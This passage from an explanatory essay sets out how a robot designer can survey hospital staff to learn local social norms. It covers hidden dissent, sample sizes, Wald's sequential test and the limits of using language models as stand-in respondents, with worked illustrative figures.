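The same problem can arise on a ward, where nearly everyone may know that people keep to the right but only the porters know that the large lift is for beds. This breaks the assumption that all questions are equally hard. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that moderate differences in difficulty do little damage overall, but they advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any one question. That warning is important for a robot's designer because the robot has to act on single norms.

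### Dissent that people keep to themselves

Even unanimous answers can mislead if people report the official norm and hide what they think. Pluralistic ignorance, which kept the college students drinking, makes this likely. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation, which was by then a minority position. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes parents who hit their children because they fear other parents would think them weak if they didn't, although many of those other parents dislike hitting too.

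People in tight societies may have more to fear from admitting dissent to interviewers, but the studies behind the tightness scores did not measure whether they hide more of it.

Suppose that on each of two wards, 60% of the nurses would really mind a warning tone at night. On the relaxed ward, a quarter of the other nurses claim to mind as well, and on the strict ward, four in five do. The shares who report the norm are then

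relaxed: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70

strict: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.92

For a margin of 5 points, the formula requires 323 respondents in the relaxed ward and only 114 in the strict one. Where more people hide their views, the designer sees more agreement, so she asks fewer people and gets a precise estimate of the wrong figure. Interviewing more nurses in the same way would not help, because their answers would have the same bias. The shares are invented and the wards would have to be implausibly large, but the problem does not depend on either.

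An old way to get honest answers is to have each nurse toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell from a yes what a particular nurse thinks. If 80% say yes, the true share is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 60%. The coin adds noise, though, so the designer needs about 2.7 times as many respondents as a direct question would need for the same precision. If people in tight settings hide their views more, getting honest answers there may take more respondents than in loose settings.

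The robot may still have to follow a norm that people secretly dislike. Under the Brown definition, a norm exists if enough people follow it and demand that others do, whatever they privately think. The robot may have to keep quiet for now, but its designer should expect the norm to weaken quickly once people discover that others dislike it too.

### Groups that a small sample misses

If porters make up 10% of the people who use a corridor and a designer asks ten users at random, the chance that none of them is a porter is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To bring that chance below 5%, the designer has to ask 29 people (0.9²⁹ is 0.047), whether the culture is tight or loose.

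Even a sample of 29 would include only about three porters on average, and if they are the only ones who mention the lift, their answers will look like mistakes. Going to the porters' room and asking three of them takes less work and is safer. The designer should keep their answers separate, because the consensus model assumes a single right answer for everyone, and the porters may have their own norms.

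### When mistakes cost more

The designer also has to consider what happens if the survey misses a norm, because breaches may cost more in a tight place. Suppose a robot follows the majority of an odd number of answers, and the designer wants the expected cost of missing an existing norm to be at most 0.1. With the earlier invented costs of 10 for a breach in a tight hospital and 4 in a loose one, the numbers of people to ask are:

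| Share who report a norm that exists | Tight hospital | Loose hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 90% if tight, 80% if loose | 5 | 9 |
| 85% in both | 9 | 7 |

If people in the tight hospital agree much more than people elsewhere, the designer can ask fewer people. If they agree only as much, the designer must ask more. In the comparison of Chinese and American opinions about household robots, agreement hardly differed between the two groups, which is closer to the second case.

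### Asking until the answer is clear

A designer can use a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which doesn't require guessing the level of agreement in advance. The designer checks the evidence after every answer and stops as soon as it is strong enough. On a ward, the designer could test whether 90% of people would say yes to a norm or only 60%. Sixty percent is a sensible figure for a norm that does not really belong to the setting, since 51% to 68% of people in the Brown experiments accepted norms from other scenes.

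A yes is 1.5 times as likely if the true share is 90% as if it is 60% (0.9 / 0.6). A no is only a quarter as likely (0.1 / 0.4). The designer starts at 1 and multiplies by 1.5 for each yes and by 0.25 for each no. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the interviews stop when the product rises above 19 (0.95 / 0.05) or falls below 1/19:

| Answers | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 yes | 17.1 | continue |
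| 8 yes | 25.6 | stop, 90% |
| 10 yes, 1 no | 14.4 | continue |
| 11 yes, 1 no | 21.6 | stop, 90% |
| 2 yes, 3 no | 0.035 | stop, 60% |

Eight unanimous answers are therefore enough, and one dissenting answer raises the number needed to twelve. A survey of fixed size would need 24 people for the same error rates. Wald's test needs about 13 people on average if the true share is 90% and about 10 if it is 60%. If the true share is between those values, the test usually needs more people and can reach either conclusion.

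With this method, interviews end early on any ward where people agree, whether it is in Auckland or Singapore. If a ward expected to be tight turns out to be divided, the designer finds out after a few conversations and keeps asking.

The designer can account for the harm of a breach by adjusting the error rates. If missing a norm would be especially harmful, the designer might lower the risk of that error from 5% to 1% and leave the other at 5%. This adds no interviews where everyone supports the norm, because eight yes answers in a row are still enough to adopt it. It does add interviews where people doubt the norm, because rejecting it now takes four no answers in a row instead of three.

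The test has weaknesses of its own:

- Respondents must answer independently. Eight nurses from one shift who have just discussed the robot over coffee are closer to one respondent than to eight.
- The error rates apply to each norm separately. With 40 norms and a 5% error rate, the designer should expect up to two mistakes. Each respondent can answer questions about all 40, and the designer can drop a question once its answer is clear.
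- Eight unanimous answers from a random sample still leave a 43% chance that it contains nobody from a group that makes up 10% of users. The designer should run the test separately for nurses, porters and patients, or at least speak to a few people from each group before stopping.
- People can hide their views from a designer who uses Wald's test as easily as from any other. Unanimity among people who are afraid to dissent would only end the interviews sooner.

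### Language models as respondents

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can estimate without any interviews how appropriate people find a behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 555 people in the United States, who rated behaviour such as playing cards in church or flirting during a job interview. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were closer to the group's average than any individual's ratings were. When the model had to use whole numbers, as the people did, it still came closer than 553 of them.

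Haggstrom (2025) explains in *LLM knowledge of social norms* that good performance here means deviating as little as possible from the average human judgement. People with unusual opinions score badly by that standard even if they know what others think. A designer would also never rely on one nurse, so the model should be compared with the average of several people.

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* comes closer to a fair comparison. In it, 320 people estimated the American averages for 555 scenarios, and six language models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour had to be entirely right or entirely wrong. But each model made similar errors every time it answered, and the errors were also similar across models, so averaging several models improved the estimates very little. Combining human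 and model estimates worked better than using models alone.

Shared errors limit how many respondents a model can replace. Suppose one person's rating is typically 1.2 points away from the ward's true average, and the model's estimate is typically 0.4 points away. The average of n people is off by about 1.2 / √n, so the model is worth as much as

(1.2 / 0.4)² = 9 people

If the model's error doubles to 0.8 in another country, its estimate is only about as accurate as the average answer from two people, or from one person if the error triples. These figures are invented. Asking the model a hundred times, or asking five models, barely improves the estimate because the same error recurs each time.

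No published study appears to have tested whether the models' errors are larger outside the United States. They may well be, since American life is well represented in the text models learn from. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, but a better model could still apply American norms when asked about an Estonian library.

Eriksson and colleagues measured 150 everyday norms in 90 societies, and their data could be used to test the model's estimates. Researchers should check whether the model can predict how far each society departs from the global average for the same behaviour in the same setting. A simple correlation between the estimates and the real ratings would be too easy a test, because the type of place matters so much more than the country that a model could repeat American norms for all 90 societies and still achieve a high correlation. Researchers would also have to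 confirm that the published results were not in the model's training data.

If a model passed such a test, a designer could use its estimate as the starting point for Wald's test. If its predictions justify odds of 4 to 1 that a norm holds, the product starts at 4 instead of 1, and four unanimous yes answers are enough instead of eight. If the odds are 4 to 1 against the norm, the designer needs eleven. A wrong starting estimate makes a wrong decision more likely, so the product should start at 1 when there is no evidence from the country in question.

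Until then, a model is more useful for drafting the questions than for answering them. It can list many behaviours that might annoy people in a hospital corridor at night, including prohibited ones that nurses would not think to mention. The list is much less likely to include the porters' wish to keep the large lift free for beds if nobody has ever written it down.
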